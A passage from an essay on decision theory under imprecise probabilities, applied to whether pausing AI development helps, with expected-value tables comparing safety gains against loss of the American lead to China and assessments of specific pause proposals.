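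DiGiovanni's summary *Cluelessness* (2026) collects several versions of this reply. Lewis argues that skilled forecasters beat chance with precise predictions about world politics, so careful guesses about which actions do good should too. Carl Shulman, who made the slack argument against early pauses, rejects imprecise credences because he thinks coarser credences lead to worse predictions and decisions. DiGiovanni answers that "better decisions" usually means decisions that score well on some precise set of probabilities, which assumes what the critics want to prove. He adds that success in predicting near-term politics is weak evidence of skill in judging the far future.

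Both sides have a point, because the numbers in the formula are of different kinds. Whether Chinese developers will be ahead in 18 months is much like the questions forecasters already answer, and the forecasts can be checked, unlike a guess about what centuries of authoritarian rule would be worth. We can therefore reasonably insist on a fairly precise estimate of displacement while leaving the value of an authoritarian future unspecified.

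Taking the middle of each range isn't a neutral way to get precise numbers either, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. The midpoints of the three ranges are a displacement of 16.5 points, a safety gain of 0.055 and an authoritarian future worth 0.5. Together they give a change in value of −0.03, which counts against the pause. But the high figure for displacement is ten times the low one, so someone might use the geometric mean instead, which is about 9.5 points. The change in value is then just above zero. If they also use the geometric mean for the safety gain, the change in value falls to about −0.015.

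### Whether the ranges are too wide

Another reply accepts ranges of probabilities but says the proposed ranges are wider than the evidence justifies. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued that no plausible amount of imprecision undermines the case for work to reduce AI risk. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire. People are unaware of many possible consequences, and the ones they think of may be a biased sample.

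His worked example is research on controlling AI systems. He supposes that it makes a permanent takeover by rogue AI two percentage points less likely and permanent rule by benevolent humans one point more likely, with most of the remaining point going to outcomes he can't describe. On his scale, a future under rogue AI is worth 0.7. If a future under benevolent humans is worth 2, the research improves the expected outcome by 0.0058. If that future is worth only 0.2, the research worsens it by 0.0122.

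Anyone who is sure that benevolent humans would do better than rogue AI can reject that reversal. But DiGiovanni gives other examples, such as safety research that makes AI companies complacent. The ranges in the pause example are narrow by his standards, because they leave out uncertainty about how good or bad a catastrophe or a democratic future would be.

Philosophers have no agreed method for deciding how wide a range of probabilities should be. Mogensen discusses a proposal that the range should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, along with a counterexample. In it, someone tosses a coin drawn at random from an urn where every coin biased towards its black side has a partner equally biased towards its grey side. The coin could have any bias, but the right probability to assign to grey is exactly one half. So a long list of possibilities doesn't by itself justify a wide range.

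Moderately narrower ranges would settle some cases. Suppose an authoritarian future in which humanity survives is worth between 0.3 and 0.7 times as much as a democratic one, and a pause improves safety by between 0.03 and 0.05.

| Lead lost | Displacement | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| About one month | 2 to 4 points | +0.003 to +0.039 |
| 4.5 to 6 months | 16 to 23 points | −0.112 to −0.007 |

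On these assumptions, a pause that shortens the lead by a month is robustly positive, and the six-month American stop discussed earlier is robustly negative. The comparison is too favorable to the shorter pause, which would probably improve safety less. If its safety gain might be only 0.01, its overall effect could be positive or negative. The result for the six-month stop is also fragile, since a safety gain of 0.06 could make it positive. Even so, people with moderate views on all three quantities have more reason to oppose a six-month stop by the United States alone than to say that nobody can tell whether it would help.

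### Setting some effects aside

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, defend the common-sense idea that people may ignore the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In one version of their theory, people choose based on what is best for the largest groups of people about whom they are not clueless. A donor could then choose malaria nets because they protect children, and ignore the nets' unknown effects on the distant future. The main objection is that such rankings can be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of the theory to a series of choices keeps people from losing value by following a circular ranking.

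This theory helps less with a pause than with malaria nets. Because it sorts effects by whom they benefit, a supporter can't simply set aside the shift in the lead and count only the safety gain, nor can an opponent do the reverse. The same people alive today could die if developers lost control of AI, or live under an authoritarian order if China took the lead. Someone who can't weigh those dangers against each other may be clueless about a pause's overall effect on almost everybody. That might leave only smaller effects to consider, such as delayed medicines or fewer cyberattacks, which are not the reasons people proposed a pause.

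### Pauses with less room to go wrong

Governments can also choose a policy whose worst case is mild. The next table still uses the full range for an authoritarian future, down to 0.1, and shows the most displacement a pause could cause and still be robustly positive.

| Smallest safety gain | Largest displacement | Lead it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 points | About two weeks |
| 0.03 | 3.6 points | About 1.3 months |
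| 0.05 | 5.8 points | About two months |

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days doesn't clearly meet this standard. If it delayed American developers by 3.5 to 5 months while China continued at normal speed, displacement would be about 12 to 19 points. To be robustly positive, the wait would have to remove 11 to 19 points of a 20-point risk. A 14-day wait across the American industry might delay developers by two to four weeks and would need to remove only one or two points. It is unknown whether two weeks per model would achieve that.

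Several features would narrow the range further. A fixed end date, or an automatic end if China comes within a few months of catching up, limits displacement. Strict chip controls during the pause also limit it by slowing rivals. Letting researchers keep using current models for safety work makes a wasted pause less likely. Two other features address the dangers in DiGiovanni's example. If the pause starts when models reach a certain ability, rather than on a date chosen years ahead, researchers are more likely to have something relevant to study. If developers restart in stages, the accumulated chips and ideas can't all go into one huge leap.

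The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has few of these features. Its pause has no fixed end, so nothing limits displacement, and its precursor clause could deprive safety researchers of the models they need. A pause that required China to join would cause almost no displacement if inspectors could detect cheating, but it might never begin.

Suppose a light package of rules causes 1 to 2.5 percentage points of displacement and removes 2.5 to 4 percentage points of risk. Across the full range of values for an authoritarian future, the package improves the expected outcome by 0.004 to 0.034. Doing nothing would then be impermissible under maximality, because the package is better on every assignment. Comparing the options by their worst expected values would also favor the package over both doing nothing and a full halt.

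But maximality would still allow the full halt, which could gain 0.08 if everything went well. DiGiovanni stresses that a robustly positive option need not be better than one whose sign is unclear. He also warns that a policy can do harm by displacing one that might have done more good. Light rules would no longer be robustly positive if they made Congress feel that it had dealt with the problem and stop pressing for a treaty.
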